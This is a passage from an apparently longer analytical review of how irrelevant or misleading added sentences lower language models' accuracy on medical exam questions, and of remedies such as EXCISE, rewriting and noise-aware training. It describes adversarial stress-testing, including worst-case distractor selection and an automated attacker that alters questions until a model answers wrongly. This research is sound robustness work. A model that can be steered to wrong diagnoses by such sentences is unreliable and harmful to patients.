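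The evidence partly answers this. GPT-4 got a third of the open questions wrong even without small talk, so many of them were hard for it, yet its score didn't fall when small talk was added. On the X-rays, the old reports lowered GPT-5's odds of a correct answer by about 15% and LLaVA's by 48%, so GPT-5 looks more robust on that scale too. Open questions would also make MedQA useful again for testing current models. When Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) removed the answer options from MedQA and two similar collections in *From Small to Large*, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

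### Remembered answers

Models may have memorised some of MedQA's public questions, which could either exaggerate or hide the effect of a distractor. A model that has memorised an answer does not need to use the evidence, so it would look better at ignoring irrelevant evidence than it is.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs that models had memorized the questions by showing them only the answer options and asking them to reconstruct the question. Another model judged whether the result matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model on 9.3%. All 12 models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. But most of their correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct, so this kind of memorization does not explain most of their success.

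The method gives only a rough estimate of memorization, because a model may work out a question it has never seen from unusual options, or may have memorized an answer without being able to reconstruct the question. Suppose that a model has memorized 26% of the answers and that distractors never affect those questions. If its overall accuracy drops by 3.8 points, its accuracy on the remaining questions drops by about 5.1 points. Memorization would then hide part of the weakness, but a model would need to have memorized far more answers for an 11-point drop to look like a 4-point drop. In the neurosurgery study, whose questions were not public, proprietary models again lost less accuracy than general open models.

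## Which added evidence does the harm, and in which cases

The two views rest partly on different experiments. The largest losses in MedDistractQA came from sentences written around a wrong option, whereas GPT-4's scores held steady when the added text was small talk unrelated to the options. The cases also differed, and the models were much closer to a wrong answer in some than in others. Whether an added sentence changes an answer depends on how strongly it suggests a wrong option and how close the model already was to choosing that option.

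### How a small push becomes a wrong answer

A language model gives each option a score and chooses the option with the highest. The scores are logarithmic, so a lead of 1 means that the model considers one option about 2.7 times as likely as another. The margin is the lead of the right option over the best wrong one. Suppose that an added sentence raises the score of that wrong option, relative to the right one, by an amount d. The answer flips when:

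d > margin

A sentence with d = 1 can change the model's answer to one question but not another, even if the model originally answers both correctly. Suppose the margin on the first question is 0.4, so the model favours the right option by about 1.5 to 1. Adding the sentence reduces the margin to −0.6, and the model gives the wrong answer. If the margin on the second question is 3.0, or about 20 to 1, the sentence reduces it to 2.0, which is still more than 7 to 1, and the answer stays right. The sentence divides the odds by about 2.7 in both cases, but it lowers the accuracy score only in the first.

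A question is hard for a model when its margin is narrow, so flips should be concentrated on hard questions. If a model's margins on the questions it gets right are spread evenly between 0 and 5, a push of 1 flips 20% of those answers, compared with 10% for a stronger model whose margins are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The smaller losses of better models, the main support for the second view, could therefore come from a smaller push, wider margins or both.

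"Hard" here means hard for the model, and an exam stage or a label such as MuddyMaze's "Challenge" is only a rough guide to that. Accuracy also need not fall most on the hardest set of questions, because questions the model already gets wrong can't lower its accuracy further.

### MEDQA-TD and the closest calls

MEDQA-TD provides the best test of the margin explanation. Hong and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write eight sentences of each MedDistractQA type (Nonliteral and Bystander) for each of the three wrong options in a MedQA question. The same model then labeled each sentence with the option it evoked, first with the options in their usual order and then in reverse. Hong and colleagues threw out sentences that evoked the right option or no option at all.

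GPT-OSS-120B next answered the question with each surviving sentence in place, without reasoning first. Hong and colleagues kept the sentence that gave the largest value of:

score of a wrong option − score of the right option

In one example, the right answer is smudge cells, a kind of damaged white blood cell, and teardrop cells are a wrong option. The added sentence says that the patient's aunt has a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers. Llama 3.1 8B switched its answer to teardrop cells. When it reasoned in writing, it called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue. At least in this case, labeling the sentence irrelevant didn't stop the model from using it, so asking a model which sentences are relevant is a poor test of whether it ignores the others.

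All nine open models lost between 19 and 32 points on each type of sentence, 9 to 20 points more than they lost on MedDistractQA. They chose the targeted option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as on the clean questions. None of the nine was used to choose the sentences, so what makes a sentence effective against GPT-OSS-120B also works against other models. The two reviewers found no changes to the correct answer in their sample of 100 questions, so such changes cannot explain losses of this size.

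Higher accuracy on the clean questions gave little protection against the added evidence. MedGemma-27B started almost 12 points above Llama 3.1 8B but lost about as much on average, 21.4 points against 21.1. Its odds of answering correctly fell slightly more, by 61% against 57%.

Hong and colleagues then took the questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B had answered correctly and sorted them by margin, or how strongly the model had favored the right option over the targeted one. In the quarter with the narrowest margins, 57% to 78% of the answers flipped to the targeted option, depending on the model and the type of sentence. In the quarter with the widest margins, 10% to 25% did. This strongly supports the margin explanation, at least in two small models, though a wide margin did not always prevent a flip.

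The added sentences also raised the score of the targeted option when Hong and colleagues removed the patient's case and left only the question and the options. The models can't have been misreading the patient's findings there, because the prompt contained none. The effect seems to come largely from the verbal link between the sentence and the option, which fits the idea that models treat such a link as an exam hint.

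### Sentences that point nowhere in particular

Choosing the worst sentence accounts for part of the accuracy loss on MEDQA-TD. Hong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B first with a random sentence for a random wrong option, then with a random sentence for the selected option, and finally with the selected sentence. Each step lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points. Subtracting both steps from the full losses shows that even a random sentence lowered Llama's accuracy by at least 7 points and Qwen's by at least 14.

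Every distractor sentence in the draw had been written to suggest a wrong option and had passed a check that it did so. The comparison therefore measures the effect of choosing among targeted distractors and does not cover untargeted ones.

In a further experiment, Hong and colleagues took questions that already contained a targeted distractor and added one to three sentences from other questions. The added sentences shared no content words with the answer options. The researchers then blocked the model from using one sentence at a time and counted how often its answer changed. With one added sentence in the case, blocking that sentence changed 10% to 14% of the answers, compared with 8% to 10% for an ordinary sentence of the case and 31% to 42% for the targeted distractor.

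The borrowed sentences therefore had about as much influence as a typical line of the vignette, which is more than irrelevant text should have but far less than the targeted distractor had. Accuracy rose by 3.6 to 6.9 points when Hong and colleagues increased the number of borrowed sentences from zero to three, because the added sentences weakened the targeted distractor's effect. The experiment always included a targeted distractor, so it doesn't show how much the borrowed sentences would lower accuracy by themselves.

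### Searching for a failure

A little arithmetic shows how much a search can change the picture. Suppose that any one irrelevant sentence has a 3% chance of flipping a model's answer, and that a researcher tries 24 of them on the same question, as many as MEDQA-TD starts with for each type. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is:

1 − 0.97²⁴ = 0.52

Adding one sentence at random would flip 3% of the model's right answers, while keeping the most harmful of the 24 candidates for each question would flip 52%, with the same model and the same sentences. The worst-case figure would be 22% with 8 candidates and 95% with 100. A worst-case result therefore means little unless the researchers state how many candidates they tried.

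In practice the candidate sentences are not independent. Two jokes about teardrops, for example, will tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the search less productive than the formula suggests. MEDQA-TD also picks its sentences with one model and tests them on others, and a sentence that causes errors in the first model may not do so in the rest. The calculation shows the direction of the effect and how large it could be, but it doesn't estimate the effect in any actual benchmark.

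*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested models on MedQA questions they had already answered correctly. An automated attacker altered each question for up to five rounds, using the model's earlier replies to choose each change, and stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong answer. On average, 94% of the initially correct answers became wrong. The lowest rate was 69%, for OpenAI's o4-mini.

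Only one of the attacker's six methods, which Pan and colleagues call narrative distraction, fits the definition of an irrelevant distractor. It adds a plausible aside, such as an unrelated diagnosis in a relative or a pet, without changing the answer. Another method adds sentences that support a wrong answer, for example by saying that a colleague prefers it. The other four change the task by replacing the right option with "None of the options are correct", adding about four new wrong options, inserting an impossible measurement that the model has to report, or reversing the question so that it asks which treatment is not the best. Reversing the question was the most effective method on MedQA, with an average failure rate of 60% when used alone.

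The 94% therefore doesn't estimate how often irrelevant evidence misleads a model. The starting point differs from an ordinary exam because Pan and colleagues told the models that more than one option could be correct. This instruction alone lowered the median score from 86% to 80%. The repeated attempts also matter, because a model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time has a 41% chance of getting it wrong at least once in five tries, even without an attack. A fair baseline would ask the unchanged question up to five times and stop at the first error.

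### Random and related text outside medicine

Few medical studies have compared random additions with targeted ones, but researchers in other fields have compared random text with related text. *Lost in the Noise* made this comparison using NoisyBench, a set of eleven tests covering science questions, document search, social bias and software tool use. It added a random document, a random conversation from another chat, or a "hard negative", which is a passage written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

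Relative to the clean scores, overall scores fell by 8% to 64% with random documents, 16% to 29% with random conversations, and 30% to 81% with hard negatives. Some of these losses are exaggerated because the overall score is a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can greatly reduce. The 64% drop was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 1.7. With an ordinary average, its loss would be about 25%.

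GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, is the part of NoisyBench most like a medical exam. The table shows the average score for each type of model.

| Models | No added text | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four proprietary or large open models | 80.8 | 73.8 | 71.9 |
| Three smaller open models | 55.9 | 36.3 | 49.5 |

The four stronger models lost about as much accuracy with random documents as with hard negatives, and both losses were large enough to cast doubt on the view that capable models ignore irrelevant material. In the smaller models, random documents reduced accuracy three times as much as hard negatives did, the opposite of what we would expect if text did more harm the more it resembled the question. One smaller model scored 17.4 with a random document, well below the 25 expected from guessing. It probably failed to follow the task or give usable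 answers, since nothing in an unrelated document would steer it towards the wrong options.

*Lost in the Noise* also states that purely random text can weaken a model's safeguards, citing a fall from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of social bias. But its detailed results list 60.5 as the score with hard negatives and 90.0 as the score with random documents.

The random documents and hard negatives in NoisyBench came from different sources, so they may differ in length and style as well as in topic. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (*MUDDLE*, 2026) controlled for this. They asked 270 questions about long documents, such as reports and manuals, and surrounded each document with two or four others. The added documents either were on the same topic but did not contain the answer, or came from the same pool but had been chosen for a different question. Both kinds were 10 to 40 pages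 long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Source alone | Two random | Two related | Four random | Four related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Adding four random documents tripled the typical amount of text and lowered these models' accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 points. Related documents lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy further than random ones did, by an extra 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four. This difference was statistically significant when Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues pooled the two sizes. The gap was smaller for the other models, and in one case for each of them random documents did more harm. Each condition was run only once, so a reversal of a point or so may be chance. The results are good evidence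 that long stretches of random text need not do much damage, but how much worse related text is remains weakly supported.

### Why the first related passage can matter most

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave models general-knowledge questions and a long text in which one passage held the answer. The rest of the text was either harmless filler (repeated lines about green grass and blue sky, or random Wikipedia passages) or passages related to the question that did not contain the answer. They kept the length of the text fixed and varied the share of related passages. Accuracy fell steeply as that share rose from zero to 10%, then much more slowly. In one test with about 128,000 tokens of text, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy occurred within that first 10%, compared with the 10% expected if every related passage did equal harm.

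Their explanation rests on attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much weight to give each part of the text as it writes. The weights add up to 1, so passages compete for them. Leaving out the question and instructions, and giving the passage with the answer a strength of 1, its share of the attention is:

share = 1 / (1 + total strength of the other passages)

Suppose the right passage has a strength of 1 and competes for attention with 100 others, and that an unrelated passage has a strength of 0.01 and a related one 0.5. If none of the others are related, their total strength is 1 and the right passage gets 50% of the attention. If ten are related, the total is 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 and the right passage's share falls to 14%. If all 100 are related, the total is 50 and the share is 2%. The first ten related passages cause about three-quarters of the fall, because the later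 ones mostly take attention from one another.

If clinical cases work the same way, one related remark could cause most of the loss of accuracy that ten would cause, and deleting half the distractors would help very little. The Amazon study fits this pattern only in part, because the effect of its red herrings kept growing after the first one. A hundred-word vignette is also much shorter than a novel-length text. Gao and colleagues explain how passages compete for a model's attention, but a model can still answer correctly when the right passage has lost part of its share.

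In an arithmetic study that followed the one by Shi and colleagues, Yang, Huang and colleagues found that the number of steps in a problem also matters. They generated each problem from a diagram of its steps, so they could vary the number of steps and the number of distractors separately. Errors increased with the number of distractors, and they increased faster in problems that needed more steps. One possible reason is that a distractor can cause an error at each step. If the chance is 2% per step, a distractor causes errors in about 4% of two-step problems and nearly 10% of five-step problems. Many exam questions also have several steps. To answer the question about the man with bladder cancer and hearing loss, a candidate has to infer the side effect, then the drug, then how the drug works. Such a question could be vulnerable even if the model would choose the final answer by a wide margin.

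### Findings that really favour the wrong diagnosis

The additions discussed so far should not have changed the diagnosis. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with misleading evidence as well as irrelevant text. Its benchmark, MEDEVM, turns 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each. The model sees one finding at a time, together with ten possible diagnoses, and after each finding it either waits or commits to a diagnosis. The benchmark marks the earliest point at which the findings identify the right diagnosis, based on agreement among three other language models.

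In the first comparison, Feng and colleagues stopped each case at several points and made two copies. They repeated an earlier finding in one copy and added a remark such as "The weather is sunny today" to the other. Neither addition contains new information, yet the model's next response differed between the copies in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. A difference could mean two different diagnoses, or a diagnosis in one copy and a decision to wait in the other.

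This comparison includes no copy of the case without an addition, so it cannot show whether the remark about the weather or the repetition caused the change, or whether either made the model less accurate. In another test, Feng and colleagues gave the same ten diagnoses different letters, and 9.7% to 28.8% of the final outcomes changed. This suggests that much of the instability is general and does not depend on irrelevant remarks.

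The second comparison used 318 cases, with a wrong diagnosis chosen for each and two findings, one weak and one strong, written to support it. In one case, a man's hearing loss comes from a ball of fungus in his middle ear. The added finding is a pressure test that points to fluid behind the eardrum, a more common problem. Later in the case, tissue examined under the microscope shows the fungus. When the added finding came early in the case, final accuracy was 1.0 to 26.7 points lower with the strong version than with the weak one.

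The 26.7 points measure the difference between the effects of two misleading findings, so the loss compared with an unaltered case could be larger. Part of the difference reflects reasonable inference, because the pressure test is real evidence of fluid before anyone has looked at the tissue, and a good doctor would take it seriously. A model makes a mistake if it commits to that diagnosis too soon or keeps favoring it once the fungus has appeared. Feng and colleagues found signs of the second mistake. After all the evidence had arrived, the models gave the wrong diagnosis 4.4 to 12.5 percentage points more probability if the early misleading finding had been strong.

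They also tried adding the finding after the decisive evidence. In one case, a woman's X-rays show dye passing from a fallopian tube into her bowel, which reveals an abnormal connection between the two. The added finding is an inflamed cervix, which she could easily also have but which doesn't explain the dye. When the added finding was strong, like this one, the models ranked the right diagnosis first 3.9 to 17.9 percentage points less often than when it was weak. These losses are harder to excuse because the earlier evidence had already settled the diagnosis.

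Qwen3-8B had the smallest losses, but that does not make it the most robust model. It committed to a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 99% of the original cases and was right in about 11%, so it had few correct diagnoses that a misleading finding could change. Qwen3.6-27B, a far more accurate model, had the largest accuracy loss.

False medical claims are a separate problem because a model can resist them only if it knows or checks the facts. Discarding irrelevant sentences would not help, because a claim about the right treatment is relevant whether or not it is true. In Zhou and colleagues' MedMisBench, misleading context nearly halved average accuracy. That context included invented rules, altered numbers and false statements about guidelines.

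### What each kind of addition can show

The word "noise" covers all of these additions, but a fall in accuracy has a different meaning for each.

| Addition | What a fall in accuracy can show | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random distractor | Unrelated material harms the model on average | Whether repeated draws give the same result, and whether any borrowed finding was a real clue |
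| Targeted distractor, not selected for its effect | A link to a wrong option can sway the model | Whether the effect survives without answer options |
| Targeted distractor, selected as the worst | Serious failures exist and researchers can find them | How many candidates they tried, and on which model |
| Misleading evidence | The model gives a finding too much weight or fails to revise its view | How far the finding should have changed the diagnosis |
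| False medical claim | The model accepts something untrue | Whether the model knew the correct fact |

Only the first two rows bear directly on whether models keep their accuracy when ordinary irrelevant evidence is added, and the first has the least medical data. The results with targeted sentences show that a verbal link to a wrong option is enough to mislead many open models, especially on close questions, but they do not show that any irrelevant detail will do the same. The claim that random text does not reduce capable models' accuracy fits the results from MUDDLE better than those from NoisyBench.

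A better experiment would add a random sentence, an unselected targeted sentence and a selected targeted sentence to separate copies of the same clinical case, keeping length and position the same. It would also record the model's score for each answer option, to show whether the added sentences change a stronger model's scores less or whether that model starts with a wider margin between the correct answer and the others. None of the studies described here did all of this.

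## Whether the weakness can be removed

Hong and colleagues tested how much of the harm from a distractor can be undone by blocking attention to it in four open models, so that the models could not use the sentence when processing the rest of the prompt. Average accuracy on MEDQA-TD, their set of targeted distractors chosen for their effect, rose from 40.8% to 64.4%. The same models scored about 65% on questions without distractors, so blocking attention reversed nearly all of the loss. However, the researchers already knew which sentence to block, whereas a practical remedy would have to identify it.

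### Asking the model to filter

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant information. This had helped a little in arithmetic but did not help significantly in MedDistractQA. Hong and colleagues tried a similar instruction and two more elaborate methods. I3C has the model judge each sentence's relevance in turn, then adds those judgments to the prompt. S2A (System 2 Attention) has the model rewrite the case with only the relevant material, then answer from the rewrite.

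The table shows how much each method changed accuracy on MEDQA-TD, in percentage points, with the change on clean questions in brackets. I3C was combined with step-by-step reasoning, so it is compared with step-by-step reasoning alone. The last row is Hong and colleagues' own method, EXCISE.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Meerkat 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore instruction | −0.5 (+0.6) | −0.2 (+0.2) | −0.2 (+0.3) |
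| Labelling (I3C) | −4.7 (−4.6) | −0.7 (−0.7) | −5.5 (−8.0) |
| Rewriting (S2A) | +2.8 (+0.2) | +15.0 (−0.6) | +8.1 (+0.9) |
| EXCISE | +22.8 (−1.6) | +16.7 (−2.1) | +21.4 (−1.5) |

The instruction had essentially no effect, and labelling made the results worse. Meerkat gave its labels in the requested form only 37% of the time, so its I3C result is weak evidence about labelling, but Llama used the form 99% of the time and still did not improve. The reason may be that a labelled sentence stays in the prompt, where it can still influence the answer. For example, Llama called the parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers a red herring but then used it as a clue.

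Rewriting the question with S2A helps mainly when the model leaves the distractor out. Qwen's rewrites kept it about 88% of the time, and in those cases S2A raised accuracy by at most 0.9 points. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, kept it only about 10% of the time. Its accuracy on questions with a distractor rose from 51% to 67%, compared with 71% on clean questions, and rewriting did not lower its accuracy on the clean ones. These results are slightly better than EXCISE's with the same model. A prompt may therefore fix most of the problem for models that rewrite well.

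### How EXCISE finds the sentence

EXCISE looks for one sentence that is both driving the answer and out of keeping with the case. It starts by noting which option the model prefers and how far its score is ahead of the runner-up's. Call this lead m. EXCISE then reruns the question once for each sentence, blocking attention to that sentence alone, and measures the lead of the same option over the same runner-up, mᵢ:

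influence of sentence i = m − mᵢ

The most influential sentence is the one that most supports the model's current answer. It may be a distractor, but in a clean case it is often the decisive finding. When Hong and colleagues always blocked this sentence, accuracy on clean questions fell by 7.9 to 10.2 points.

The second score guards against this. The model reads the sentence by itself and, separately, the rest of the case by itself. Each reading produces hidden states, the numbers that represent the text inside the model. EXCISE averages them, removes a pattern common to nearly all sentences, and calculates the similarity cᵢ between the sentence and the rest of the case:

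discordance of sentence i = (average similarity of the other sentences − cᵢ) / standard deviation of the other sentences' similarities

EXCISE blocks the most influential sentence only if its discordance is above a threshold, which was 1 for Qwen and Llama and 0.5 for Meerkat.

Suppose someone adds "His neighbour's dog has rheumatoid arthritis" to the case of the man with the swollen knee, and the model scores rheumatoid arthritis 0.8 higher than gout. Blocking the added sentence changes that lead to −1.4, so the sentence's influence is 2.2. Blocking the sentence about his big toe, which supports gout, might raise the lead from 0.8 to 1.5, so its influence would be −0.7. If the sentence about the dog has a similarity of 0.10 to the rest of the case, and the other sentences average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.10, its discordance is 2.5. EXCISE blocks the sentence about the dog, and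 the model answers gout.

On MEDQA-TD, EXCISE recovered 77% to 85% of the accuracy that the three models had lost because of the distractors. On MedDistractQA, whose distractors reduce accuracy less, it raised accuracy by 5.0 to 10.7 points.

A real record might contain several stray remarks, so Hong and colleagues also ran EXCISE on their cases with one to three borrowed sentences added. It still gained 6.5 to 14.7 points with one borrowed sentence and 5.5 to 12.5 with three. With one borrowed sentence, a version that used discordance alone scored 7.2 to 10.0 points lower than EXCISE because it usually blocked that harmless sentence instead of the misleading one. Measuring influence is evidently necessary when more than one sentence looks out of place. However, each case had only one sentence aimed at a wrong option, and blocking one might not be enough if two supported the same wrong answer.

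The method needs answer options to compare. It also needs access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have. A case with n sentences takes 3n + 1 passes through the model, or about 25 for a typical question. Running them takes 18 to 20 times as long as a single pass, but still less than a second for these small models.

EXCISE lowers accuracy on clean questions, which could be a bigger problem for strong models. With Llama on clean MedQA questions, it corrected 4.7% of the wrong answers and made 6.4% of the right ones wrong, for a net loss of 2.1 points. The rates were similar on another set of medical questions where Llama started at 76.1%, but the net loss was 4.0 points because there were more right answers to lose. At the same rates, a model with 95% accuracy would lose almost 6 points, more than the average loss of less than 4 points that MedDistractQA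 caused in proprietary models. A stronger model might lose less because its margins are wider, but nobody can assume that EXCISE would help it.

### What the model's internals reveal

Hong and colleagues found that the models' hidden states contained information that could have separated the distractor from the case, even when the models gave the wrong answer. In 78% to 93% of the questions that the models got wrong only after a distractor was added, the distractor was the most discordant sentence in the case, whereas a random choice would pick it about one time in seven. Vishwanath and colleagues claim that language models natively lack the means to tell relevant information from irrelevant, but these models seem to have failed to use the information they had.

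This does not mean that the models judged the sentence irrelevant. Hong and colleagues calculated discordance from separate readings of the text, and there is no evidence that a model makes the same comparison while answering. The score also measures how well a sentence fits the rest of the case, not its likelihood ratio. The signal does not appear in every model either. In MedGemma-27B, the distractor ranked first in only 2% to 17% of questions across the five layers the researchers examined. Phi-4's rewrites are simpler evidence against the claim, because the model left out the distractor about nine times in ten when asked to keep what was useful.

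Switching off fixed parts of a model is less selective. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another, and earlier research had linked some of them to distraction. Hong and colleagues trained masks that disabled such heads, and accuracy on MEDQA-TD rose from 40.8% to 58.8%. When the added sentence pointed to the right option instead, the masks lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9%. A model that ignored the sentence would have scored about 65% both times, so the masked models had apparently learned to avoid whichever option the sentence suggested.

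Outside medicine, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, had more success with irrelevant sentences that don't suggest any answer. For example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the score of "Berlin". They stopped about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost on four tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful text. The better result may be due to the different kind of distractor, to not blocking heads known to retrieve useful information, or to both. A broader change to the middle layers removed 45% to 87% of the benefit that helpful text gave the right answer's score.

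### Training on noisy text

Dialogue training did not make the MuddyMaze models less sensitive to extra distractors, but the training texts contained no deliberate noise. *Lost in the Noise* trained three open models on questions with random or related distractors and sometimes a helpful hint. Teaching the models to imitate sample answers lowered the average score in eight of nine combinations of model and distractor type. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, worked better.

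The most successful version added a Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), which the model receives when a marked part of its reasoning copies or paraphrases the helpful information. Another language model checks the match. A model rewarded only for its final answer can succeed by guessing or remembering the answer. The share of reasoning that followed a distractor fell as training with RARE went on.

On the GPQA science questions, the two smaller models gained 6 to 22 points when trained with both RARE and the reward for correct answers. They had started at 17% to 27%, close to or below the level of guessing, so part of their gain may come from learning to give usable answers. The largest model, with 30 billion parameters, gained 2.4 to 4.3 points. RARE accounted for 0.3 to 7.3 points of the gains on GPQA, and the reward for correct answers usually accounted for more. The paper's largest headline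 gain is also too high. It reports that Qwen3-4B averaged 55.5 with random documents, an improvement of 55%, but the model's eleven scores average 44.7, an improvement of 25%.

These results are good evidence that training can reduce the weakness. They are weaker evidence that models learn to filter out irrelevant information, because the trained models also improved on questions that contained none, and none of the eleven tests involved clinical diagnosis.

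### Checking the diagnosis against the record

Feng and colleagues left the models unchanged and built a system called EVD-HARNESS around them. They tested it on MEDEVM, their benchmark that reveals findings one at a time. After each finding, the system retrieves notes from other published cases on how to tell similar diseases apart. The model may then propose a diagnosis. The same model, called a second time, reviews the proposal and must quote the findings that support it. The diagnosis counts only if a program confirms that the quotations appear word for word in the patient's record.

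Feng and colleagues inserted repeated evidence, paraphrases or irrelevant text into the cases. These insertions changed the final outcome in 8.3% to 31.7% of cases without the system, depending on the model and the insertion, and in 1.1% to 3.8% with it. Irrelevant text was no more disruptive than repeated evidence, which suggests that the system mainly reduced the models' general instability.

Much of that instability may have come from runs that ended without a diagnosis, since an outcome also counted as changed if the model gave a diagnosis in only one of the two runs. Without the system, Claude Opus 4.8 gave no diagnosis in 59.8% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave none in 39.3%, and these two models also had the least stable outcomes. In a separate test on 200 cases, showing DeepSeek only its last two actions cut its unanswered cases from 39.5% to 1.0% without retrieved notes or review.

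The system also raised accuracy by 12.0 to 51.1 points, but filtering explains little of this gain. Removing the retrieved notes lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the review lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0. The quotation check doesn't test relevance, so an exact quotation of the remark about the parrot would pass.

### Whether written-out reasoning helps

A model might be less likely to be misled by an irrelevant remark if it first writes out which findings matter. The table gives Hong and colleagues' accuracy results, in percent, when the models answered immediately, when a prompt asked for reasoning, and, for Qwen, in the mode its developers had trained to reason.

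| Model | Reply | Clean | MedDistractQA | MEDQA-TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Answer at once | 63.4 | 50.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted reasoning | 70.2 | 58.2 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Trained reasoning | 77.5 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer at once | 61.7 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted reasoning | 67.7 | 61.6 | 47.7 |
| Meerkat 8B | Answer at once | 63.0 | 53.9 | 37.7 |
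| Meerkat 8B | Prompted reasoning | 72.7 | 63.5 | 48.5 |

Prompted reasoning raised accuracy everywhere, but about as much on clean questions as on altered ones, so the drop on MEDQA-TD shrank by only 1 to 4 points. Qwen's trained reasoning cut the drop more, from 29.7 points to 20.5. The improvement is smaller when measured in odds. The distractors lowered Qwen's odds of a correct answer by 71% when it answered immediately, 66% with prompted reasoning and 62% with trained reasoning.

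Even without distractors, step-by-step reasoning can lower accuracy. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), asking MedGemma to reason step by step turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right out of 4,183 questions, a net loss of 5.7 percentage points, which is far too large to be chance. In a case of organophosphate poisoning, the model identified the poisoning and the antidote, atropine, then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would have made the patient worse. The paper attributes the failures to long replies because 90.7% of them ran past 500 characters. But 500 characters is only about 80 words, and most step-by-step answers would be longer than that, right or wrong.

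Reasoning did far more harm when evidence arrived gradually. Feng and colleagues turned on the reasoning mode of seven models, and each then committed to a diagnosis too early in at least 94% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Exam questions present all the evidence at once, so models can't make this mistake on them. *Lost in the Noise* also found that models reasoned longer and were less accurate when distractors were more like the question. The similarity could cause both effects, so this does not prove that the longer reasoning caused the errors.

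A model's written reasoning may also have little to do with its answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) made small clinical changes to questions and checked whether 14 models responded to them. When "acute mountain sickness" was changed to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same drug. In an average of 72.9% of cases across the models with visible reasoning, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same.

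This figure probably overstates the problem. In a sample of altered questions, clinicians judged the original answer still defensible 98.5% of the time, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Some changes only swapped the patient's age or sex, and a model that rightly treated the new age as unimportant and didn't mention it would count as a failure. Still, the mountain sickness example is a clear mistake, and it is consistent with Llama's use of a parrot it had just dismissed.

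On balance, a model with trained reasoning is the better choice for a complete exam-style case, but the evidence does not support relying on its reasoning to remove distractors.

### Findings that only look irrelevant

Any filter that removes distractors can also remove evidence. *Lost in the Noise* reports that methods for cleaning up a model's input sometimes discarded information needed for the task. Even a statement about a different subject can help a model answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with words such as "love" and "football", but adding that the primary language in Russia is Russian steered it towards "Spanish".

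An odd sentence may be the clue to the diagnosis, as the one about the parrot would be if the man had come in with a cough and fever. If that sentence were both the most influential in the case and the least like the others, EXCISE would block it. This seems to be uncommon in exam questions. In clean questions, the most influential sentence was also the least like the others only 12% to 13% of the time, slightly less often than chance. But EXCISE still blocked a sentence in 19% to 30% of clean questions.

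Whether a filter is worth using depends on how common harmful distractors are. Accuracy improves overall only if the share of cases that contain one is greater than:

clean cost / (clean cost + gain when a distractor is present)

EXCISE lowers Llama's accuracy by 2.1 points on clean questions and raises it by 16.7 points on MEDQA-TD, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 11% of questions contain distractors like those in MEDQA-TD. With the 5.0-point gain on MedDistractQA, that threshold rises to about 30%. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but missing a clue to a dangerous infection could matter much more than an ordinary mistake.

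EVD-HARNESS keeps the whole record, so it doesn't discard findings, but its review step can make it too cautious. The reviewer can withhold approval from a correct diagnosis, which leaves the question unanswered, and unanswered questions count as wrong. On DiagnosisArena, a set of exam-style questions, accuracy was 2.2 to 7.8 points higher without the review step when all the evidence was available from the start.

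None of these experiments deliberately tested filters on cases where the decisive clue looks irrelevant. Hong and colleagues added sentences that pointed to the right option, but those sentences were also irrelevant, so a good filter should have removed them. A fairer test would put the same detail in two cases, one where it is irrelevant, like the parrot in the swollen knee case, and one where it settles the diagnosis, like the parrot in the cough case.

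## Whether exam results carry over to real patients

The filters described above were tested on short, tidy cases with one or a few irrelevant sentences. In practice, models receive more irrelevant text, and it comes from several sources. A transcript of a consultation includes small talk. A patient's notes include paragraphs that doctors copied from earlier visits, and an X-ray may come with reports of old scans, as in Restrepo and colleagues' experiment. If the software also looks up medical articles, some of them will be irrelevant.

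### How much of a record is repeated

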